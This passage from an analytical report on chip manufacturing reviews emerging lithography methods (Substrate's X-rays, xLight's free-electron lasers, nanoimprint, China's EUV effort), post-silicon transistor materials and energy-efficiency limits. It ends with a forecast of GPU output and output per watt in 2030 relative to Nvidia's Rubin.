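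Substrate's other figures are mixed. It says its tool aligns one layer with the next to within 1.6 nm, while ASML's newest EUV machines achieve about 0.9 nm. It also claims that line widths vary by only 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for ASML. Patel and colleagues point out that chipmakers can't normally measure variation that small.

Shorter wavelengths also make random errors worse. A photon of EUV light carries about 92 electronvolts, and one with a wavelength of 6.5 nm carries about 190. The same exposure energy therefore delivers about half as many photons. The relative variation in the number of photons is one over the square root of that number, so it rises by about 44%. Doubling the energy would cancel this out, but the source would have to be twice as powerful to expose wafers at the same speed. Energetic photons also free electrons that travel through the light-sensitive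 coating and blur the pattern, and X-rays can damage transistors already built underneath.

If Substrate overcomes these problems, the main benefit would be lower cost. Patel and colleagues estimate that its machine costs about $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High-NA machine. According to TrendForce, Substrate's chief executive, James Proud, thinks the company could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from about $100,000 to $10,000 by the end of the decade. The $100,000 figure is more than twice the highest rumoured price for TSMC's A14 or A16. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5nm-class process and estimated a saving of 25% under the most favourable assumptions. The two compute dies in a Blackwell GPU cost about $900 to make, so a 25% saving would be about $225 on a product that sells for at least $30,000.

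Finer printing would bring only a limited gain in density because gates would still need contacts and spacers between them. If cheaper exposures let a chipmaker reduce its cell height by a quarter while the gate pitch stayed the same, logic density would rise by a third. That equals about three years of progress at TSMC's current rate.

Patel and colleagues think volume production could begin around the end of the decade at best, after two years to mature the process, one to design chips and one to increase output. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say its analysts had no access to Substrate's confidential information. Hutcheson (2025) is more sceptical in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography* of the publicity around a company with $100 million in funding and no product for sale. Li (2026) reports in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML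 with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* that a second start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, also wants to challenge ASML with accelerator-based X-rays.

Substrate plans to use its machines only in its own factories. If the machines work, Substrate could gain a lead over other chipmakers that ASML's customers never had over one another, because competitors couldn't buy the same machines.

### Free-electron lasers

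xLight, a Californian start-up chaired by Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive, wants to replace only the light source in EUV machines. ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. In a free-electron laser, an accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side, and they give off light as they do.

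The wavelength falls with the square of the electrons' energy, so engineers can choose it by changing that energy. *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reports that xLight expects to reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. Going from 13.5 to 2 nm would take electrons with 2.6 times the energy. But the mirrors in today's EUV machines reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so shorter wavelengths would need new optics and probably a new machine.

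In the short term, xLight's lasers would provide more light. They would stand outside the factory, and xLight (2026) says each could supply up to 16 machines. With more power, a machine could expose wafers faster, or use more photons on each feature and make fewer random errors. Patel and colleagues call this an evolutionary step, because the speed of the moving stage and the heating of the mirrors would soon limit further gains.

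The design also makes many machines depend on one laser. Patel and colleagues estimate that an EUV machine can produce over $650 million worth of finished wafers a year. If a laser feeding 16 machines stopped for an hour, it would delay about $1.2 million worth of wafers.

xLight had not exposed any wafers when Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2025. It has since received $150 million from the US government for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). An earlier announcement by NIST gives 2028 as the year when xLight plans to start using the prototype, with tests on current EUV machines. Because xLight wants to connect to machines that chipmakers already own, success would probably help all of ASML's customers.

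### Nanoimprint

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned template into a thin liquid coating on the wafer, hardens the coating with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. Because the machine doesn't project an image, the wavelength of the light doesn't limit the size of the features. Canon began selling such a machine in 2023 and rates it for lines 14 nm wide, close to the 13 nm of an ordinary EUV machine, but without the expensive light source and mirrors.

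An imprint template has to carry the pattern at its final size. A 14 nm line measures 56 nm on an optical mask but only 14 nm on the template, which makes templates hard to produce and inspect. The template also touches every wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the pattern and damage the template, which then repeats the defect in later imprints. Memory chips tolerate defects better than processors because they have spare rows of cells, so they are better suited to be the first use.

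The Chinese start-up Prinano claims to have made photonic chips on 8-inch wafers with nanoimprint, at 90% lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips guide light through channels that are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, so they are much easier to make this way than processors. For advanced logic, nanoimprint hasn't been shown to match EUV on defects and alignment.

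### China's EUV programme

No one has ever sold an EUV machine to China. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands, where ASML is based, to block such sales. China is now trying to build its own. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Asia Times relays a Reuters report that the machine produces EUV light but has not yet made working chips, and that Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

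Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss, as a major gap. Small flaws matter because the light bounces off about eleven mirrored surfaces. If each surface reflects 70% of the light, about 2% reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹). At 65%, less than 1% does, and the machine runs at less than half the speed.

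The light source is another problem. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's current production machines use about 500 watts of light, so each exposure would take roughly 33 times as long with Langdao's source. *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's specification as more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but a chip factory needs a source to run for months.

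Langdao expects mass production in three to five years. That seems optimistic, since ASML took about six years, from 2011 to 2017, to raise the power of its light source from around 10 watts to 250. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. They also suspect that the announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless.

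China has made more progress with older technology. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion machines, which print with 193 nm light through a layer of water. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the number at only five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A working Chinese EUV machine would at first lower costs more than it would raise density. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could roughly match the logic density of TSMC's N5 without EUV, but only with many exposures per layer. EUV would remove many of these steps and should improve yield.

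### Transistors three atoms thick

Some materials form stable sheets only a few atoms thick. The most widely used in experiments is molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor whose single layer is three atoms thick, or less than a nanometre. A transistor channel this thin leaks little current even under a very short gate, whereas silicon loses much of its ability to carry current when thinned to a few nanometres.

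The most detailed overview is Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues (2026), in *Chips in the Flatland*. They review the processors that researchers have built from these two-dimensional (2D) materials:

| Processor | Year | Transistors | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1-bit processor | 2017 | 115 | Four instructions |
| RV32-WUJI | 2025 | about 5,900 | Full 32-bit design, but handles one bit per cycle |
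| One-instruction computer | 2025 | about 2,000 | One instruction, with both n-type and p-type transistors |
| Newer 1-bit processor | by 2026 | 120 | Tests a method closer to factory production |

Trakarnvanich and colleagues compare these counts with Moore's law. If the count had doubled every two years from 115 transistors in 2017, a 2D processor would have had 115 × 2⁴ = 1,840 transistors in 2025. RV32-WUJI has about three times as many, so the count doubled every 1.4 years.

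This is encouraging, but it rests on very few chips, and a transistor count doesn't measure density. Most 2D circuits use channels a micrometre or more long, which gives up the material's main advantage. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, nearly 26 doublings more than RV32-WUJI, so even at 1.4 years per doubling, 2D chips would take 36 years to reach that count. Researchers might go faster because they can use tools and designs already developed for silicon.

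2D processors are also slow. Trakarnvanich and colleagues say in one place that they run about 100 times slower than the first silicon processors, and in another that they run 100,000 times slower. The smaller figure fits better, because Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740 kHz, and a hundredth of that is about 7 kHz, in line with the kilohertz speeds they report for 2D processors. They set 10 MHz as a milestone.

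Yield may be the hardest problem. In 2017, individual modules worked almost 80% of the time, but only a few percent of complete processors did. The team that built the newer 1-bit chip went through about 130 batches and got 96.5% of its arithmetic units to work, but only 61.5% of its one-bit storage circuits. About one in a hundred inverters, the simplest logic circuits, still fails. For half of all million-gate chips to work, no more than one gate in 1.4 million could fail. Spare circuits would relax this requirement, but not enough to close the gap.

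Trakarnvanich and colleagues don't expect 2D materials to replace silicon in the fastest processors in the foreseeable future, partly because metal contacts to these materials have too much resistance. The direct gain in density would be modest anyway, because contacts and spacers take up most of the gate pitch.

Stacking is more promising. Makers can add 2D transistors to a finished silicon chip at temperatures its copper wiring survives. Researchers have built a 1,024-bit SRAM block from 6,144 2D transistors and found that putting each cell on two levels cut its area by 40%. The yield was 98% on the first level and 97% on the second. In simulations, stacked 2D transistors reached ten times the density of silicon nanosheets. No one has come close to building a large circuit like that, and most 2D processors so far lack good p-type transistors, which efficient logic needs.

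The first products that use 2D transistors could therefore be silicon chips with an extra layer of memory or simple logic. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test for the coming years, which is to make a wafer with at least 10,000 working transistors with gates under 100 nm long, at a yield above 95%. They note that two other semiconductors, gallium nitride and silicon carbide, took about two decades to get from the first devices to a foundry's design kit.

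### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometre across. Electrons pass through it with few collisions, so a nanotube transistor could switch quickly at a low voltage. Nanotube circuits were developed earlier than circuits made from 2D materials. In 2019 a group at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, over twice as many as in the 2D-material processor RV32-WUJI.

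About a third of nanotubes come out metallic, so a gate can't switch them off. Makers have to remove nearly all of these and then line up the rest at an even spacing. The MIT group found a way to design circuits that tolerate one metallic tube in 10,000, whereas such a chip would otherwise need no more than one in 100 million. At one in 10,000, a processor with billions of transistors would still have a very large number of faulty tubes.

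Like 2D materials, nanotubes can go on top of finished silicon, as in the Stanford group's foundry-built chip. Its gains came from having memory close to logic, not from smaller transistors.

### Light, analog memory and superconductors

Photonic processors multiply numbers by changing the brightness or timing of light. A processor that the American company Lightmatter described in 2025 performed about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second at roughly 80 watts. The H100 performs 15 times as many operations per second and about 1.7 times as many per watt. Optical components have to be comparable in size to the wavelength of the light, which makes them micrometres across, so a chip holds far fewer of them than transistors. Light is better suited to carrying data between chips, where it could use less power than long copper connections.

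Analog in-memory chips store each weight of an AI model as the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage makes a current flow that equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so the memory does both the multiplication and the sum. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists IBM's HERMES chip at 63 trillion operations per second on 144 mm² in its low-precision mode. Per watt, it performs 9.8 trillion operations per second, 3.5 times as many as the H100 at 8 bits without sparsity. But the H100 performs 5.5 times as many per square millimetre, partly because it uses a much newer process. HERMES also stores only about 4 million weights, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need nearly 17,000 such chips. Katti and colleagues name variation between the memory devices and the low density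 of weights as the main limits, and see low-power devices such as robots as the best early market.

Superconducting chips use metals that lose all electrical resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. Their switches can run at tens of gigahertz with very little energy. But the densest circuits so far have on the order of 100,000 switches per square millimetre, about a thousandth as dense as modern logic. Removing each watt of heat also takes hundreds of watts of cooling power. The technology could therefore reduce the energy use of a very large installation, but would do less to raise the output of one chip.

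### How likely are sudden gains?

To compete with a mature process, a new method has to match its cost per working die, which depends on yield as well as wafer cost. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield is about 60%. A competitor whose wafers cost 25% less would need a yield of at least 45% to match that cost per die. Even at Substrate's target of $10,000 a wafer, the yield would have to reach about 35%. New processes often begin with low yields, while established ones keep improving.

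Chipmakers reduce this risk by introducing new tools on a few layers first, as Intel did with High-NA EUV. They also buy most of their equipment from the same suppliers, so several of them usually adopt a better machine within a few years. Both practices favour gradual progress. A breakthrough in printing alone would also leave the limits from contacts, heat and memory bandwidth unchanged.

TSMC's customers will use a new method only if it beats TSMC's best process, but because export controls restrict SMIC's access to tools, Huawei needs a method that beats only what SMIC can make without EUV. That helps to explain why Huawei was early to sell a processor with logic folded across two bonded dies, despite the extra silicon and the risk to yield. The processor's transistor density, measured by footprint, rose as much in one generation as TSMC's mixed-chip density did in about six years. Single-core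 speed rose much less, and Huawei still trails on measures other than density.

Large jumps in density across the industry therefore look unlikely before 2030. They are harder to rule out after that, because Substrate, a Chinese EUV machine or stacked 2D transistors could have matured by then, although each one seems unlikely to succeed on schedule.

A sudden stall has more precedents, and it would now affect more companies. When Intel's 10nm process was three years late, AMD could turn to TSMC. Today Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC for their best AI chips, and Samsung and Intel would struggle to replace it quickly. If A14 were also three years late, it would arrive in 2031, and the doubling time for a typical chip's density, measured from N5, would rise from 9.5 to 13 years.

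## How much room do the estimates leave?

Estimates of how far chips can still improve range from almost nothing to a factor of millions, mainly because they count different things. Physical limits probably leave room for another decade or two of efficiency gains, but they don't determine what happens in the next few years. Multiplying the plausible gains from each source gives a 2030 GPU between 1.2 and 8 times Rubin's output.

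### A forecast from 2022

*Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022) forecast that GPU performance would stop growing between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s). The forecast covers FP32 arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary cores and leaves out tensor cores.

Epoch AI fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two inputs, the number of cores and the size in the name of the manufacturing process, explained 95% of the variation in performance (on a logarithmic scale):

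**FLOP/s = 1.17 × 10¹⁰ × cores^0.92 ÷ (process size in nm)^0.40**

The formula still works fairly well. For Rubin, with 28,672 cores and a 3nm process, it gives 94 TFLOP/s, while Nvidia lists 130.

Epoch AI estimated a date by extending the trends in both inputs until each hit a limit. Process size stops shrinking at 0.7 nm or somewhat above, because 0.7 nm is the width of the thinnest fin researchers had made and not much more than the diameter of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until the cores become too simple to work well. The median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second.

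Today's chips have just reached the bottom of the forecast range. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 130 TFLOP/s in FP32, and Epoch AI lists AMD's MI325X of 2024 at about 160. But growth has been slower than the forecast assumed. Nvidia's H200, which has the same compute die as the H100 of 2022, reaches 67 TFLOP/s. Rubin is about twice as fast but uses two dies, so FP32 output per die hasn't risen in four years.

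FP32 output has stalled because Nvidia used its transistors for other things, not because transistors reached the size of an atom. Rubin has 11.7 million transistors for each ordinary core, while Epoch AI expected designers to get down to one or two million. At 1.35 million per core, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give Rubin about 680 TFLOP/s. Nvidia instead built larger tensor cores, which reach 2,000 TFLOP/s in TF32, a 19-bit substitute for FP32, and 35,000 in FP4. The output that matters for AI is therefore already well above the forecast ceiling.

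The 0.7 nm limit has also turned out to be a poor guide. Epoch AI knew that process names weren't real dimensions, but found that they closely tracked the size of a transistor's smallest part. The names no longer do, and IBM already uses "0.7nm" for a research design whose finest wires would be about 16 nm apart. In any case, process size has little effect in the formula, where going from 3 to 0.7 nm raises output only 1.8-fold.

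Epoch AI said it had left out several things, including 3D designs and explicit limits from heat. It did consider larger dies, but argued that a die ten times as large would be only about three times as fast. It based this on Pollack's rule, that performance grows with the square root of area. The rule applies when designers make a single core more complex, whereas a GPU uses extra area for more cores. Blackwell, with two dies, has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit rate.

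The pace of progress can also matter more than a distant limit. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis by a writer called Veedrac, who thought transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well 3D stacking works. The density of a typical chip now doubles every 9.5 years, and at that pace even a 20-fold gain would take about 41 years.

### The energy limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

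**minimum energy = k × T × ln 2**

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates that one joule is therefore enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs does 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule. The first number is 25 million times the second, but this ratio doesn't directly measure how much more efficient chips could become, because it compares erasing a single bit with doing a whole multiplication or addition. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

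Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, made a more practical estimate. CMOS is the technology of nearly all digital chips. Ho and colleagues added up the energy that a 4-bit operation needs for switching transistors and for charging wires:

**energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²**

The results are in femtojoules (fJ), thousandths of a picojoule, and attojoules (aJ), thousandths of a femtojoule. Ho and colleagues gave each input a range:

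- An operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches, each using 0.03 to 1 aJ.
- It charges 30 to 3,000 wires, each 12.5 to 190 nm long.
- The voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.
- The capacitance of the wires is between a tenth of today's value and today's value.

In the middle of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 0.05 fJ. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations and arrived at a central estimate of 0.21 fJ per operation. This is higher than the sum of the two middle values because the total is large whenever either part is large.

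If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation would need at least 3.4 fJ. The H100 uses about 700 fJ, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. That estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Rubin uses 450 to 575 fJ per 16-bit operation at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so a factor of 130 to 170 remains. That is a little over seven doublings. How long they would last depends on which trend continues:

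- Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's top GPUs doubled every 1.57 years.
- Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years for leading GPUs and TPUs.
- Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI chips gave three years.

At these rates, chips would reach the central estimate in 11 to 22 years. The limit applies only to conventional digital chips. Analog circuits could go below it, and so could reversible circuits, which recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat.

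### Are chips already near a floor?

Katti and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They write that the best current systems are approaching an energy floor for CMOS, "typically estimated around 100 fJ/operation". But one of their two sources, the study by Ho and colleagues, gives a limit about 30 times lower at 16 bits and 470 times lower at 4 bits. The closest figure in that study is about 150 fJ, which is the energy current chips use for the arithmetic alone in a 16-bit operation, rather than a limit.

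Some existing chips also use less than 100 fJ per operation, so that figure can't be a floor for CMOS in general. Katti and colleagues' own table includes Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip, at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, which is 67 fJ per operation. Rubin needs about 71 fJ per FP4 operation, even counting all the site's power. If a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation, as some researchers prefer, Rubin's figure doubles to 143 fJ. A floor of 100 fJ might therefore hold for some formats and ways of counting.

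Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) give the newest overview of these energy scales in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. They estimate that a reliable switch needs at least about 0.4 aJ, because thermal noise would cause too many errors below that. Their simulations of a modern nanosheet-type transistor give 30 to 50 aJ.

| What the figure covers | Energy |
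|---|---|
| Erasing one bit (Landauer's bound) | 0.0000029 fJ |
| One reliable switch, theoretical minimum | 0.0004 fJ |
| One switch of a modern transistor | 0.03–0.05 fJ |
| FP4 operation, limit by Ho and colleagues | 0.21 fJ |
| 16-bit operation, same limit | 3.4 fJ |
| FP4 operation on Rubin, whole site | 71 fJ |
| Floor quoted by Katti and colleagues | 100 fJ |
| 16-bit operation on Rubin, whole site | 625 fJ |
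| Operation on a GPU or TPU, according to Mamaluy and colleagues | 10,000–100,000 fJ |

Most of the spread comes from differences in what counts as an operation. Multiplying and adding two numbers takes thousands of switches, according to Mamaluy and colleagues, and each switch also has to charge wires. The number format accounts for another factor of 9 on Rubin, or 16 in Ho and colleagues' calculation.

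The figures for whole systems also depend on how busy the chip is. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate an energy per operation 16 to 160 times what Rubin's peak 16-bit rate implies. A Rubin GPU generating text for one user reaches about 0.2% of its FP4 peak. If it still drew full power, each operation would take about 30,000 fJ, which is within that estimated range.

Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better transistors alone can bring the gains governments want. The US Department of Energy aims for a 100-fold improvement in ten years, which would require a doubling every 1.5 years. Mamaluy's group proposes analog circuits that replace thousands of switches with a few movements of charge, though these circuits would need transistors designed for the purpose.

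### From Rubin to a GPU of 2030

None of these physical limits will stop growth by 2030, so a forecast for that year has to start from what chipmakers can build. The table starts from Rubin, considers only a single package, and multiplies the low cases for each source of growth together, then does the same for the high cases. The ranges are rough judgements based on current products and roadmaps.

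| Factor | Low | High | What the high case requires | Can makers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.2 | 1.25 | N2 and A16 deliver what TSMC promises | Yes, in small steps |
| Silicon area | 1 | 2 | Four large compute dies side by side | Yes, with more wafers and power each time |
| Stacking | 1 | 1.5 | A second layer of logic, and a way to cool it | Perhaps, by adding layers |
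| Number formats and design | 1 | 2 | Wider tensor cores, or 4-bit formats that can replace 8-bit ones | Mostly not |
| Clock rate | 1 | 1.1 | About 2.6 GHz | Hardly |
| **All together** | **1.2** | **8.3** | | |

The density gain is 1.25× over N3E, but closer to 1.2× over the slightly denser N3P. A newer process such as A12 could add another 20%, but TSMC doesn't plan to start producing it until 2029. Nvidia tends to adopt processes late, and Rubin uses a version of a process that entered production in 2022.

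Past trends would require the following gains over the same four years:

- 2^(4 ÷ 2.3) = 3.3× at a doubling every 2.3 years, the slower trend for 16-bit performance
- 2^(4 ÷ 1.32) = 8.2× at a doubling every 1.32 years, the trend for Nvidia's best GPUs

The low case would be close to a standstill, while the high case would just match the faster trend. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3.1×, or a doubling every 2.4 years, which is close to the slower trend. If each factor were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and all were independent, the result would be between 2.1× and 4.7× about four times in five. But the factors are not independent, because larger area, stacking and faster clocks all use the same limited power and cooling, so the high case is less likely than this calculation implies.

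Silicon area could still exceed its range. If Nvidia filled one of the ten-die packages that TSMC plans for 2028, the high case would rise to about 20×. But Nvidia has reportedly dropped even its four-die package, so ten dies by 2030 would be a surprise.

### The same estimate per watt

Computing per watt will probably grow more slowly than computing per package, because a second die or layer uses about as much power as the first. Only the manufacturing process and better design help much. At best, the power savings TSMC promises for N2 (30%) and A16 (another 20%) would raise output per watt by 1 ÷ (0.70 × 0.80) = 1.8×. If GPUs got only half of these savings, the gain would be 1.3×. Number formats and design could multiply the gain by another 1 to 2×, as in the estimate per package.

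Output per watt would therefore grow by 1.3× to 3.6× by 2030, with a middle value of 2.2×. Doubling every three years would give 2.5×, every two years 4×, and every 1.57 years 5.8×. Even the high case falls short of the two faster trends. An operator with a fixed electricity supply can expect a clear slowdown, even if output per package keeps to its slower trend.

Combining the two estimates gives the power a future package would need. In the middle case, 3.1 times the output at 2.2 times the efficiency would need about 1.5 times Rubin's power, or 2,600 to 3,300 watts. The high case would need 4,200 to 5,300 watts, plus whatever the faster clock adds. Cooling and power delivery could probably improve enough for the middle case, but the high case would be much harder.

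### Will new sources keep appearing?

Researchers have predicted a slowdown around 2030 for some time. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) gave two reasons why transistors would stop shrinking by then: gates would reach a minimum length of 4 to 5 nm, below which heat switches them at random, and lithography would reach its limit around 2029. Neither limit looks likely to arrive that soon. Gates are still about 13 nm long because other problems stopped them from shrinking first, and TSMC plans to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030. Constantin also expected 3D designs to raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, an estimate that now looks far too high. Folding logic in Huawei's phone chip raised density by about 54%.

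A newer argument is about the supply of design ideas rather than the size of transistors. Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI, known for his work on running models with short number formats, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPU performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then, he writes, makers have added "one-off features that exhaust quickly", such as tensor cores, HBM, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks any further change to number formats will only trade computing speed against memory use. He says improvements to whole racks may continue a little longer, but expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027.

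Dettmers is right that most of these features can improve performance only once. But his claim about 2018 doesn't fit the price data, which show 16-bit performance per dollar roughly doubling from the H100 to Blackwell. Rubin then raised FP4 output without using a shorter number format, but mostly by doubling the width of the tensor cores, which Nvidia can't do many more times.

Dan Fu of the AI cloud company Together AI replied that there is plenty of room left in existing chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak, and inference often less than 10%. Better software could get more useful work from a chip without new hardware. This gain is also limited, because going from 20% to 100% would be a factor of five, or about three years of growth at the fastest trend, and no real program gets close to 100%.

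The best argument against a slowdown is that progress has long come from one-time gains. In 1975 Moore thought designers had nearly finished packing circuits more tightly, yet transistor counts kept doubling every two years for decades. Del Sozzo and colleagues found annual growth of 68.7% for Nvidia's top GPUs, only slightly below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. A series of separate improvements has therefore produced growth almost as fast as Dennard scaling did in its best years.

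From the K20X in 2012 to Blackwell in 2024, the 16-bit rate rose 635-fold while density rose tenfold. Everything else contributed a factor of about 63, or fourfold every four years. If gains from these other sources kept arriving at that rate and density rose by only 1.2 to 1.25×, a GPU in 2030 would have about 4.9 times Rubin's output. The middle of the ranges in the table implies only 2.6× from sources other than density. To match the past rate, makers would have to exceed the middle of the range in nearly every area or find a source of gains that the table doesn't include.

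The outlook is less favourable after 2030 if no new source of gains appears. Suppose density keeps doubling every 9.5 years, makers double the silicon in each package every four years, and all other gains stop. Output per package would then double every 2.8 years, with most of the growth coming from using more wafer area per package.
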